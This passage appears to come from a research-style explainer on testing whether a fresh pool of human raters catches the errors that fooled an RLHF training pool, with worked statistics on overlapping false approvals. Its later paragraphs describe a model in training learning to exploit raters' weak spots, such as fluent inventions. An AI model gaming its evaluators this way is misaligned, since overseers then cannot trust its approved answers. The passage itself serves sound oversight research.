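The new pool approves 30% of the 200 wrong answers, compared with the training pool's 40%. If the pools made independent errors, we would expect 24 wrong answers to fool both (200 × 0.4 × 0.3). Instead, 48 do, far more than chance could plausibly explain. The new pool approves 60% of the wrong answers that fooled the training pool, but only 10% of those the training pool caught.

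The 60% figure matters most because RLHF favors answers that the training pool approves. If training eliminated every error that the training pool could catch and left the others in their original proportions, the new pool's false approval rate would double from 30% to 60%. The 60% figure is based on 80 answers, so its margin of error is about 11 points.

Some of the overlap may arise because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 100 of the 200 errors are subtle, and that the training pool approves 70 of them and the new pool 54. Of the 100 obvious errors, the training pool approves 10 and the new pool 6. If the two pools made mistakes independently within each category, they would share about 38 approvals, rather than the 24 expected when difficulty is ignored. The remaining 10 shared approvals suggest a more specific shared weakness, such as trust in a confident tone.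 Whatever the cause, the new pool is a poor check on subtle errors.

The test should also include correct answers, since evaluators who reject everything would approve no errors. Evaluators shouldn't know which answers are test items, or they may check those more carefully. Because researchers know the correct verdicts, they can pay for accuracy on these answers and see whether the overlap shrinks. If it doesn't, the evaluators probably need more information or skill rather than a larger bonus.

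Planted errors may differ from the errors that training produces. A person who plants an error has to think of it and know that it is wrong, and usually makes only a few attempts. A model in training produces a huge number of answers and is reinforced for those that score well, so it can learn to exploit weaknesses in the raters that nobody thought to test. Suppose the new pool approves 10% of simple factual slips and 50% of fluent inventions. A planted set with equal numbers of each gives a false approval rate of 30%. If 90% of the trained model's errors are fluent inventions and the rest are simple slips, the real rate is 46%. Planted errors can also overstate the real rate if researchers hide errors better than the model does.

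Researchers can reduce this problem by adding wrong answers from the trained model, including some that the training pool rejected, and repeating the test after each round of training. They still need tasks with answer keys, or experts with enough time and access to the sources, to identify those answers as wrong. The test won't include any errors that the experts also miss.
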